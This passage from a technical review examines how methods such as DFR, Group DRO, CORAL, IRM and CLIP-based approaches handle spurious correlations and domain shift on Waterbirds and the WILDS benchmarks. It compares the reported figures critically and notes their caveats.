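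The last row of the earlier table fits this account. Without ImageNet pretraining, the ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and refitting its last layer raised that only to 53.9%. The small training set is probably part of the reason. On the much larger CelebA, a network without pretraining reached 85.0% after the refit, so ERM can learn the reliable feature without pretraining when it has enough data.

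### What remains of the background

DFR does not change the features, so they keep all their information about the background. To measure that information, Izmailov and colleagues fitted a last layer that predicts the background instead of the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.4%, about the same as for predicting the bird. Training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to predict.

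The new last layer could in principle ignore this information. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced DFR and give the accuracy for each group:

| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

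Le and colleagues report 92.6% as DFR's worst-group accuracy because they track the group that was worst under ERM. By the usual definition, which takes the lowest accuracy of any group under the model being tested, DFR's figure is 91.3%, for landbirds on water.

For waterbirds, the gap between the two backgrounds shrinks from 23.7 points to 2.5, which is within sampling error. For landbirds, it shrinks from 13.1 points to 4.2, which is more than five standard errors, so the background still affects the answer. DFR reduces the cue's influence without removing the cue, and fitting another last layer to skewed data could easily restore the model's earlier reliance on it.

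This is true even though DFR sets about 65% of the last layer's weights to zero on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues looked for an explanation in photographs of skin lesions, where colored patches appear beside many benign lesions and no malignant ones. They made heatmaps showing which parts of the image individual features responded to. Some features responded mainly to the patch, and DFR dropped them. Others responded to the lesion. A third kind responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise, and DFR kept some of these.

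A linear layer can sometimes separate the bird from the background when a feature mixes them. If one feature adds the two together and another contains only the background, the layer can subtract the second from the first. It can't do this for a feature that switches between bird and background, because no fixed weight suits both cases. Fixing such a feature would require changing an earlier layer.

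The evidence for switching features comes from a few heatmaps of skin lesions, not from Waterbirds. Le and colleagues caution that it may not generalize and that the heatmaps may be inaccurate. In their results, DFR raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8% but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%, a drop that worst-group accuracy does not show. Since neither group has a patch, part of the change probably comes from giving the two classes equal weight in the refit, which makes the model more likely to predict "malignant".

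### Editing a layer with ten cleaned images

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (March 2026), Yang, Akhtar and colleagues change a model's earlier layers directly. Their method needs pairs of images, one containing the misleading feature and a copy with it removed. For skin lesions, they made the copy by covering the colored patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture.

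The method treats a layer with weights $W$ as a memory that turns an input pattern $k$, the "key", into an output $Wk$. Let $k^*$ be the key that the misleading image produces, and $v^*$ the output that the layer gives for the clean copy. The edit changes the weights so that $k^*$ leads to $v^*$:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top.$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys the layer has already received, and the method fits the vector $\Lambda$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $k^{*\top}C^{-1}k$. This number is small for keys that have little in common with $k^*$, so the edit should have little effect on most other images.

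The best layer to edit varies between models. To find it, the method gradually blends the misleading image into the clean one and measures how much each layer contributes to the change in the network's output. It edits the layer with the highest score in the direction of the planned edit, then repeats the search. It stops when the two images produce nearly the same output or when overall accuracy has fallen by more than a fixed amount.

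Yang and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and ten cleaned images:

| Method | Worst group | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 62.9% | 87.7% |
| Group DRO | 63.6% | 87.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the cleaned images | 63.1% | 86.5% |
| Editing the last feature layer only | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Editing the layers the method selects | 69.2% | 87.7% |

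The edit gains 6.3 points without reducing overall accuracy, which is a good result from ten images. But the edited model still misclassifies almost a third of the worst group. The 2.3 points gained by selecting the layer are less than one standard error if the errors are independent, so the Waterbirds results provide little support for that part of the method.

The comparison with Group DRO is even less informative. Group DRO scored 63.6%, barely above the original network and far below the 82% to 91% in experiments that trained a whole ResNet-50. The smaller network is unlikely to explain all of that difference, and poor tuning is a more plausible cause.

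The theory behind the edit also does not fully fit Waterbirds. It assumes that the network was trained on both the misleading and the clean version of an image, but Waterbirds shows each bird on only one background.

### Removing a background direction

Steering changes the features of an image while the network is in use and leaves all the weights as they are. *SwordBench*, published in May 2026, tests a simple form of it. Suppose $v$ is a direction of length 1 in the space of features that corresponds to a land background. The method removes that direction from the features $h$ of each image:

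$$\bar{h} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

A linear classifier with weights $w$ then gives the score

$$w \cdot \bar{h} = w \cdot h - (w \cdot v)(v \cdot h).$$

The score stays the same for every image only if $w$ and $v$ are at right angles. If the direction for "land" overlaps with the one for "landbird", removing the first also removes part of the second.

On Waterbirds, it is easy to find the wrong direction. One obvious method is to subtract the average features of images with water from those of images with land. In the training set, however, 98.4% of the birds on land are landbirds, compared with 14.8% of those on water. If bird and background contribute separately to the features, the difference between the averages is

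$$(\text{land} - \text{water}) + 0.836 \times (\text{landbird} - \text{waterbird}).$$

A background direction found by random sampling follows the type of bird nearly as much as the background. This happened in preliminary experiments for *SwordBench*, so the benchmark keeps the type of bird fixed. It finds the land direction by comparing landbirds on land with landbirds on water, and the water direction by comparing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land. This limits the sample size, because the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land.

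*SwordBench* uses three pretrained networks: CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. It trains a small bird classifier on the features of each network, then removes a background direction and measures the change in accuracy on images without that background. It calls this change collateral damage. The table also gives the AUC, which is the probability that an image with the background scores higher along the direction than one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

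| Network and method of finding the direction | AUC, land / water | Collateral damage in points, land / water |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear classifier | 0.98 / 0.98 | 5.6 / 4.7 |
| DINOv2, linear classifier | 0.97 / 0.94 | 2.6 / 1.0 |
| SigLIP, linear classifier | 0.99 / 0.98 | 11.6 / 2.5 |
| SigLIP, each feature weighted by its own AUC | 0.97 / 0.96 | 1.1 / 0.2 |
| CLIP, main axis of the differences between pairs | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.8 / 0.0 |

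The linear classifiers detect the background almost perfectly, but removing their directions can change the bird classifier's accuracy considerably. Removing the direction in the last row hardly affects that accuracy, but it also achieves little because the direction barely detects the background.

The 11.6 points don't necessarily measure lost information about the bird, because every Waterbirds image without land has water. The land and water directions are also nearly opposite, so removing one removes much of the other. If the bird classifier was using the water, its accuracy would change even if all the information about the bird survived. *SwordBench* reports the size of each change in its main results, but not whether it was a gain or a loss. If the Waterbirds figures follow the same practice, some of the changes could be improvements. The benchmark classes Waterbirds as a low-quality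 dataset for this purpose, mainly because of the opposite directions, and puts its results in an appendix.

Removing one direction from a model's features doesn't erase the background. After *SwordBench* removed the water direction from CLIP's features, the land direction still detected land with an AUC of about 0.94, down from 0.98. When it removed the land direction instead, the AUC for detecting water fell from 0.98 to about 0.84. Repeating the removal until no linear classifier can find the background would be more thorough, but *SwordBench* avoids this because each further step risks removing more information about the bird.

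## How the methods fared on the WILDS datasets

The Waterbirds training set normally contains every group in the test set, but in nine of the ten WILDS datasets, the test data come from hospitals, cameras or other sources that the training set lacks. Koh and colleagues therefore tested Group DRO as well as CORAL and IRM, two methods that try to make a network treat all domains alike.

### CORAL and IRM

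Both methods add a penalty, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, to the average loss. Like Group DRO, they need domain labels only during training.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, penalizes a network if its features have different statistics in different domains. Let $\mu_d$ be the average feature vector in domain $d$, and $C_d$ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Apart from constant factors, the penalty for two domains is

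$$\lVert \mu_d - \mu_{d'} \rVert^2 + \lVert C_d - C_{d'} \rVert^2,$$

where the second term adds up the squared differences between matching entries of the two matrices. If one hospital stains its slides a deeper purple than another, a feature that responds to purple has a different average at each, and the penalty pushes the network to stop using it.

CORAL's penalty can also remove useful information. If one wildlife camera mostly photographs impalas and another mostly ocelots, a good feature for recognizing impalas should have different averages at the two cameras, but CORAL penalizes that difference too.

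Invariant risk minimization (IRM) lets the features differ between domains but penalizes the network if the best classifier on top of them also differs. Suppose a bird's background matches its label in 95% of the photographs from one source and 80% of those from another. For a classifier that uses only the background, coded as +1 or −1, the weight with the lowest loss is $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ for the first source and $\ln(0.80/0.20) \approx 1.4$ for the second. ERM on an equal mixture would give a weight of about 1.9, making predictions underconfident on the first source and overconfident on the second. A feature that identifies the bird equally well in both sources has the same best weight in each.

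Finding the best classifier for every domain at every training step would be slow, so the usual version of IRM checks only whether rescaling the network's scores $f$ would lower the loss $L_d$ in each domain:

$$\sum_d \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} L_d(w f) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2.$$

The derivative is zero if the scores already have the best scale for that domain. In the example, neither derivative is zero at a weight of 1.9, so the network incurs a penalty for using the background.

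### The WILDS baseline experiment

Koh and colleagues chose the learning rate and other basic settings for ERM and generally reused them for the other methods. They tried three penalty strengths for CORAL and four for IRM, and kept Group DRO's step size at 0.01. They used out-of-distribution validation data to tune the penalties and decide when to stop training. Most results are averages over three training runs, but those for Camelyon17 use ten runs and those for CivilComments use five.

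These are the scores on the official test sets, where higher is better:

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | not tested | not tested | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
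| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Outside CivilComments, the only method that beat ERM was CORAL, by 1.8 points on iWildCam. That gain is doubtful, because CORAL scored lower than ERM on both the validation cameras (37.0 against 37.4) and the cameras used in training (43.5 against 47.0).

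On Camelyon17, CORAL was slightly more accurate than ERM at the fourth hospital, which supplied the validation data, but 10.8 points less accurate at the fifth. The weakest penalty available performed best in tuning for both CORAL and IRM on this dataset, which suggests the penalties did not help much.

IRM did especially badly on iWildCam. It scored only 22.4 even on familiar cameras, and this low score did not come with better performance on new ones. Koh and colleagues suspect a technical problem, because the usual estimate of IRM's penalty can be biased when some domains have few examples.

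Reusing ERM's settings may have lowered some of Group DRO's scores. On Waterbirds, Group DRO needed early stopping or a much stronger L2 penalty than ERM normally uses. The WILDS experiments used early stopping but did not search separately over L2 penalties for Group DRO. However, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that such methods also generally failed to beat ERM on DomainBed, a collection of older domain generalization datasets, so the result is not unique to WILDS.

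### Where the CivilComments gain came from

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 56.0% to 70.0%. It used four groups, which combined the toxicity label with whether a comment mentions Black identity. Koh and colleagues also tried simpler ways of training:

| Training method | Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 56.0% |
| Equal sampling | Toxic or harmless | 69.2% |
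| Group DRO | Toxic or harmless | 69.1% |
| Equal sampling | Toxicity and mention of Black identity | 66.2% |
| CORAL | Toxicity and mention of Black identity | 65.6% |
| IRM | Toxicity and mention of Black identity | 66.3% |
| Group DRO | Toxicity and mention of Black identity | 70.0% |

Balancing toxic and harmless comments accounts for 13.2 of the 14.0 points that Group DRO gained. The remaining 0.8 points are less than the variation between training runs. CORAL and IRM sample all groups equally by default in WILDS, and neither did meaningfully better than equal sampling alone on the same groups, so their penalties contributed almost nothing.

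More detailed groups didn't solve the problem either. Group DRO using all 512 combinations of toxicity and the eight identities as groups performed about as well as the other Group DRO models. With the four groups in the table, results improved slightly on comments that mention Black identity but got worse on some others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ identity.

### Why more weight doesn't help with an unseen hospital

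Giving domain $d$ a weight $w_d$ in training has the same effect as training on the mixture

$$\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}} w_d P_d.$$

Toxic comments are a minority of the CivilComments training set, but the set has thousands of them, enough for the network to learn from. Giving them extra weight makes them common in the training mixture.

On Camelyon17, group DRO can weight the three training hospitals in any mixture, but no mixture reproduces the fifth hospital's slides. It improves the worst result among the training hospitals, which helps at a new hospital only if the network happens to learn features that also work there. Group DRO's score of 68.4% is within the noise of ERM's 70.3%.

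Group DRO did worse than ERM on iWildCam, scoring 23.9 against 31.0 on new cameras and 37.5 against 47.0 on familiar ones. Two features of the data may explain this. Some cameras have very few pictures, so sampling cameras equally repeats those pictures many times. The labels also contain errors, because some ecologists give every frame in a burst the same label, even if the animal has already left. A camera with many such errors has a high loss, so Group DRO gives it more weight.

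On FMoW, Group DRO scored 30.8% on the worst region, Africa, slightly below ERM, even though Africa appears in the training set. ERM did badly on Africa only in images taken after the training period, so a method that gives more weight to regions with high training loss would not have favored Africa.

### Which validation set to trust

On six WILDS datasets, tuning ERM on out-of-distribution validation data worked about as well as tuning on in-distribution data, or better. But on DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that choosing models on in-distribution data led to better results on new domains.

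Koh and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the domains. WILDS datasets tend to have many domains, while DomainBed datasets have a few that can be very different, such as cartoons and photographs. Performance on one group of cameras probably predicts performance on another, but performance on cartoons may not predict performance on sketches well. The two teams' procedures also differed somewhat.

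The WILDS evidence for out-of-distribution validation is also weaker than it first appears, because the largest benefit, 4.5 points on Camelyon17, is less than two standard errors given the variation between runs. Out-of-distribution validation was never clearly worse on the six datasets, so it is worth using when the data are available, but the results don't settle the disagreement.

### WILDS 2.0 and unlabeled data

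In an update called WILDS 2.0, Sagawa and the WILDS team added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten datasets, because unlabeled data are often plentiful where a model will be used. A hospital that wants to use a tumor detector, for example, usually has plenty of slides, even if no pathologist has labeled them. The team left out Py150, because the labels for autocompletion come from the code itself, and RxRx1, because unlabeled data for its task are not usually available.

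They tested three families of methods:

- *Domain-invariant methods* make features look alike in labeled and unlabeled data. CORAL can do this, and so can DANN, which trains a second network to tell the two sources apart and penalizes features that make this easy.
- *Self-training* treats some of the network's own predictions as labels. Pseudo-Label updates these predictions in every batch. FixMatch does too, but predicts from a lightly altered image and trains on a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student finishes training one network before using its predictions to train the next.
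- *Self-supervised pretraining* uses a task that needs no labels. SwAV learns to put altered copies of the same image in the same cluster, and masked language modeling learns to fill in hidden words.

The table compares ERM with the best of these methods on each dataset. ERM used data augmentation (randomly altered images) on the first four datasets and balanced classes on CivilComments.

| Dataset | Source of the unlabeled data | ERM | Best method with unlabeled data |
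|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Other cameras | 32.2 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) |
| Camelyon17 | Test hospital | 82.0 | 91.4 (SwAV) |
| FMoW | Test years | 34.8 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) |
| PovertyMap | Test countries | 0.49 | 0.45 (SwAV) |
| GlobalWheat | Test sessions | 50.5 | 49.3 (Noisy Student) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Test scaffolds | 28.3 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) |
| CivilComments | Other comments | 66.6 | 66.9 (Pseudo-Label) |
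| Amazon | Test reviewers | 54.2 | 53.9 (masked language modeling) |

Only Camelyon17 and FMoW show a clear gain. On Camelyon17, ERM scored 70.8% without augmentation and 82.0% with it. The augmentation included random color changes, which imitate differences in staining. SwAV scored 91.4%, close to the 92.3% it scored on the training hospitals, but more than half of its 20.6-point gain over ERM without augmentation came from augmenting the labeled images.

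Noisy Student reached 86.7% on Camelyon17, compared with 71.0% for FixMatch and 67.7% for Pseudo-Label. The timing of the self-generated labels may be one reason, since a network that labels new slides from the start of training can learn from its own early mistakes.

Faulty implementations probably didn't cause the poor results, because every method the team checked except CORAL beat ERM in a standard test of moving from photographs to sketches. The difference more likely comes from the data. The successful methods relied heavily on image augmentation, which has no well-developed equivalent for text or molecules.

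For some datasets, the team also had the true labels of the "unlabeled" examples. Training with these labels raised ERM's score from 32.2 to 44.0 on iWildCam and from 34.8% to 58.7% on FMoW. The additional images therefore contained much useful information that the methods did not extract without labels. True labels added only 2.8 points on CivilComments and 2.2 on Amazon.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

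More recent work on the image datasets usually starts from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. CLIP does poorly on these tasks without further training. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report that the base-size CLIP model, ViT-B/16, scores 11.0 on iWildCam and 18.7% on FMoW.

In the same comparison, the newer network with ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.6 on new iWildCam cameras and 47.2 on familiar ones, against 31.0 and 47.0 for the original ERM baseline from 2020. Nearly all the improvement is on new cameras, which shrinks the gap between familiar and new ones from 16.0 to 11.6 points.

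Morelli and colleagues propose SAE-FT, which limits how fine-tuning can change a model's features. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break the features into recognizable concepts, then penalizes activating concepts that were inactive for an image before fine-tuning. SAE-FT added 2.5 points on iWildCam and 2.6 on FMoW. A simpler penalty on any change in the features gave the same result on FMoW but did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam.

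Other methods use a few unlabeled images from the test domain to adapt the network, which makes the task easier than the original WILDS one. Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen (*Proposal2Adapter*, 2026) train a second network that takes up to 16 images from a new camera and generates a small change to CLIP's weights for that camera. They also report results for ERM on the same version of CLIP, which helps separate the method's effect from the network's. The figures below come from their comparison, except those for SAE-FT and the original baseline. The comparison includes published results for the two other adaptation methods, L2C and DA-MergeLoRA.

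| Network | Method | Sees unlabeled test images | iWildCam | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original WILDS networks | ERM | No | 31.0 | 32.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ERM | No | 35.2 | 39.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | SAE-FT | No | 38.1 | 42.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | L2C | Yes | 35.2 | 40.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DA-MergeLoRA | Yes | 33.6 | 52.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Proposal2Adapter | Yes | 39.2 | 46.5% |
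| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | L2C | Yes | 48.6 | 46.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | Proposal2Adapter | Yes | 44.9 | not reported |

On iWildCam, the size of the network matters most. Moving L2C to the larger network raises its score by 13.4 points to 48.6, slightly above the 47.0 that ERM reached on familiar cameras in 2020. The best method on the smaller network beats ERM by 4.0 points. The table has no ERM result for the larger network, so it doesn't show how much of the 48.6 is due to L2C itself.

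*Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025), which introduced L2C, reports that it beat an earlier method on iWildCam by 5.1 points with the smaller network and 2.1 with the larger one. On FMoW, the corresponding leads were 3.1 and 0.3 points. With the smaller network, L2C only matches ERM on iWildCam, which a comparison limited to similar methods would not show.

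On FMoW, however, DA-MergeLoRA beats ERM on the same network by 12.9 points in worst-region accuracy. It trains a small set of extra weights for each training domain and blends them to suit the test images. Its average accuracy over all regions is almost the same as ERM's (57.6% against 57.3%), so nearly all the benefit goes to the worst region. That is what a robustness method should do, but I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it, because no other method in the table comes close on FMoW and DA-MergeLoRA does worse than ERM on iWildCam.

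More labeled cameras also help a great deal. Kamakshidasan and colleagues added 1,264 cameras, using labels that the benchmark normally hides, and raised the score from the 39.2 in the table to 43.6. This 4.4-point gain is about as large as the method's lead over ERM.

The improvement on CivilComments has been smaller. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 58.6% for ERM, 69.0% for Group DRO, 69.3% for JTT, 71.0% for its own method and 72.9% for LEIA, the best in the comparison. Balancing the two classes had already reached 69.2% in the original WILDS experiments. DFR, fitted to group-balanced training data, scored 58.0%, no better than ERM, although it is among the strongest methods on Waterbirds.

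### The leaderboard and the data

WILDS used to have a public leaderboard with rules that made results easier to compare. For example, Camelyon17 entries needed ten training runs, and general-purpose methods trained from scratch had a separate track from those that used pretrained networks or color augmentation. The leaderboard is "no longer actively maintained", according to the WILDS package page. To find the current best result, readers have to search individual papers and check which network each method started from and whether it used images from the test domains.

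The maintainers have moved the current dataset archives from CodaLab, the original host, to a collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. OGB-MolPCBA still comes from the Open Graph Benchmark's servers. The contents, splits and scoring rules are unchanged, so new results remain comparable with old ones in those respects. If an installed copy of the package still tries to download from CodaLab, users have to update the code or download the files by hand.

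## Vision-language models on Waterbirds

CLIP is the starting point for most recent work on the WILDS image datasets, and researchers can test it on Waterbirds without training it on any Waterbirds images. This is called *zero-shot* classification. If a zero-shot model does worse on waterbirds on land than on waterbirds on water, the skewed training set can't be the cause. The cause has to be the model's pretraining, the wording of the task or the pasted images themselves.

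### How CLIP chooses between two labels

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, a vector, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Pretraining on 400 million images and captions moved each picture's vector toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a bird, a researcher writes a sentence $t_y$ for each label $y$, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the label whose vector points in the direction closest to the picture's:

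$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \ \cos\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_y)\big),$$

where $\phi_I$ is the image network and $\phi_T$ the text network.

This procedure can match the text to the background as well as to the bird. If captions that mention waterbirds mostly come with pictures of water, a picture of a lake may match "waterbird" well even when the bird in it is a landbird.

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, measured the zero-shot accuracy of two CLIP models on each group. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives the same four figures for OpenAI's CLIP. In the table, "background gap" is the average accuracy on the two groups with matching backgrounds minus the average on the two with mismatched backgrounds. "Label gap" is the average accuracy on the two waterbird groups minus the average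 on the two landbird groups.

| CLIP model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Background gap | Label gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2023) | 93.4% | 44.9% | 59.0% | 91.6% | 40.5 | +6.1 |
| ViT-L/14, high resolution (2023) | 99.3% | 90.2% | 34.0% | 55.6% | 15.4 | −50.0 |
| OpenAI's CLIP (2022) | 99.1% | 90.5% | 70.1% | 88.3% | 13.4 | −15.6 |

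The two models from 2023 both have low worst-group accuracy, but for different reasons. The ResNet-50 version relies mostly on the background and classifies more than half of landbirds on water as waterbirds. ViT-L/14 rarely predicts "waterbird". It misclassifies 44% of waterbirds even on water backgrounds, which reliance on the background can't explain.

The background still affects ViT-L/14. Its error rate on landbirds rises from 0.7% on land to 9.8% on water, but this increase adds little to a gap measured in percentage points.

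### What the label contributes

The label "waterbird" is awkward for this test because it contains the name of the misleading background. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, avoided this problem on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto city or country scenes. Their prompts name types of car, such as "sedan" and "pickup", instead of "urban car" and "country car".

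Published zero-shot results for the same network also differ. For ViT-L/14, *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 45.3%, while *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 31.9%. Different prompts are a likely reason. In the 2026 paper, adding the background to the prompt, as in "a photo of a waterbird in land", lowered worst-group accuracy to 10.4% with ViT-L/14 but raised it from 35.4% to 49.8% with ResNet-50.

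The method in the 2023 paper removes the directions that correspond to the backgrounds from the label vectors and leaves the image vectors unchanged. In the comparison by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, this raised ViT-L/14 from 31.9% to 58.9%, so a good part of the failure came from the label vectors.

Using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem. In June 2026, Roder and Schweighofer tested ViT-bigG-14, a much larger CLIP model trained on about two billion web images, using the bare class names. Its worst-group accuracy was 31.5%, and its accuracy across all test images was 60.0%, below the 77.8% that a model would get by always answering "landbird".

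In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues found a similar pattern across 194 models, though they did not test Waterbirds. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, but its correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars, where both the scene and a second pasted object can mislead the model. The amount of pretraining data predicted worst-group accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars.

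### Correcting CLIP with reference images

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues propose *density-aware translation* (DAT), which adjusts CLIP's scores without retraining it. The idea is that a picture can match a prompt well and still look unlike the pictures the prompt is meant to describe. On Waterbirds, DAT works as follows:

1. Choose 56 typical training images from each of the four groups as references.
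2. Compute the similarity $s_g$ between the new picture and a prompt for each group $g$, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land".
3. Find the picture's ten nearest reference images in each group, and measure how isolated the picture is compared with them:

$$D_g = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{o} \frac{r(z)}{r(o)}.$$

Here $z$ is the picture's vector, the sum runs over its ten nearest references $o$, and $r$ is the distance from a point to its tenth-nearest reference. A value near 1 means the picture fits in with the group, and a higher value means it lies outside.

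4. Divide each similarity by a power of this number,

$$\tilde{s}_g = \frac{s_g}{D_g^{\lambda}}, \qquad \lambda = 10,$$

and choose the label with the highest score. The method also considers an average score for each label, which combines its two corrected scores with the similarity to a prompt that doesn't mention the background.

Suppose a gull in a forest has a similarity of 0.24 to "landbird in land" and 0.23 to "waterbird in land", so plain CLIP would misclassify it as a landbird. If $D_g$ is 1.10 for the first group and 1.04 for the second, the corrected scores are $0.24/1.10^{10} \approx 0.09$ and $0.23/1.04^{10} \approx 0.16$, and the gull is correctly classified as a waterbird.

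These are the worst-group accuracies from June 2026. In the third column, CLIP predicts the background of each reference image, so the method needs only bird labels.

| CLIP model | Zero-shot | DAT, guessed backgrounds | DAT, true backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 64.0% | 75.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 79.8% | 83.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 75.1% |

DAT's gains are large, but the method is only loosely zero-shot. The full version uses 224 images with group labels, the same number that group subsampling trains on, including every waterbird on land in the training set. With $\lambda = 10$, a 1% change in $D_g$ changes the score by about 10%, so the reference images can easily outweigh the text. DAT may work largely by comparing new images with labeled ones. A simple classifier fitted to the same 224 images would be a useful baseline, but the main comparison includes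 only methods that the field counts as zero-shot.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on the skewed images

Yang and colleagues also trained CLIP on the Waterbirds training set. They froze both networks and adjusted only the final projections, which map images and text into the shared space. Besides ERM and Group DRO, they tried CLIP's own loss, with each bird's label written as a caption. Their own method adds terms to this loss that separate the two classes and the descriptions of different backgrounds. The version in the table describes the backgrounds in words, so it doesn't need a background label for each training image.

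| Training | ResNet-50, worst group | ResNet-50, average | ViT-L/14, worst group | ViT-L/14, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 44.9% | 90.8% | 34.0% | 88.5% |
| ERM | 54.4% | 93.5% | 58.1% | 96.8% |
| Group DRO | 73.7% | 83.3% | 90.8% | 94.1% |
| CLIP's own loss | 77.1% | 81.3% | 89.7% | 97.2% |
| CLIP's loss with the added terms | 77.5% | 84.7% | 89.7% | 97.1% |

The paper emphasizes gains of 23 and 32 points over ERM, but training with CLIP's ordinary loss already provides nearly all of that improvement. The added loss terms more clearly improve the heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the answer. In the worst group with ResNet-50, a score for how well the heatmap fits the bird rose from 0.13 to 0.50. All the fine-tuned models benefited from group labels, because the team stopped training at the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

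Changing only the projections raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 34.0% to about 90%, so the frozen image network's output must already have contained enough information to distinguish the birds fairly well. Zero-shot classification failed partly because it didn't use that information well.

### Chat models and the SpurLens results

A multimodal chat model answers questions about an image in words, so the question can include a definition. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) listed the seabirds and waterfowl that count as waterbirds, then asked whether the image contained one. They report results for three open models but identify one only as "Qwen", although the current version of the paper covers both Qwen2-VL and Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026.

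| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Background gap | Label gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.0% | 64.0% | 81.4% | 94.6% | 22.6 | +7.9 |
| LLaVA | 99.8% | 77.4% | 13.2% | 59.3% | 34.2 | −52.3 |
| Llama | 70.9% | 39.0% | 79.9% | 94.3% | 23.2 | +32.2 |

All three models do worse when the background doesn't match the bird. LLaVA also tends to answer "no", while Llama tends to answer "yes" and does so even for 29% of the landbirds on land.

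Hosseini and colleagues interpret the gaps as a clear sign of spurious correlations, but they exclude Waterbirds from their main results for two reasons. The images are synthetic, so a model may fail because they look unlike anything in its training data. Waterbirds was also designed for an experiment that includes training, and chat models are tested without that step.

The second reason limits what a gap can show about learning, but the gap is still meaningful. A model whose answer changes with the background will make mistakes on gulls in forests, wherever it learned to do so.

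The main SpurLens experiments use ordinary photographs instead of synthetic images, so pasted edges can't have caused the results. GPT-4 suggests cues that often appear near an object, and a detection program finds photographs of the object with and without them. On the COCO photograph collection, the models recognized objects less often when the cues were missing. The drop ranged from 10.5 points for Qwen3.5 to 20.4 points for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the method reports the cue with the largest gap for each object.

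### Telling a model to ignore the background

Roder and Schweighofer, who developed the background-swapping method AutoBackSwap, also tested Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a chat model that reasons in writing before it answers. They asked the model whether the picture showed a landbird or a waterbird species and added "Ignore the background for your answer." In June 2026 they reported an accuracy of 86.5% over all test images and a worst-group accuracy of 70.6%, about 4 points below that of the ResNet-50 they trained with ERM.

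They don't give the other group accuracies or identify the worst group. The model got about 97% of the remaining images right if the worst group was landbirds on water, and about 88% if it was waterbirds on land. The first case would suggest a problem mainly with water backgrounds, while the second would be consistent with a more general problem with the labels.

Performance fell substantially without the instruction to ignore the background, so the reliance on the background was at least partly avoidable. SpurLens found that similar instructions helped much less on ordinary photographs. Warning older Qwen, Llama and LLaVA models about misleading surroundings did not reliably reduce their performance gaps. The two experiments used different models, tasks and images, so it is unclear which of these explains the difference in results.

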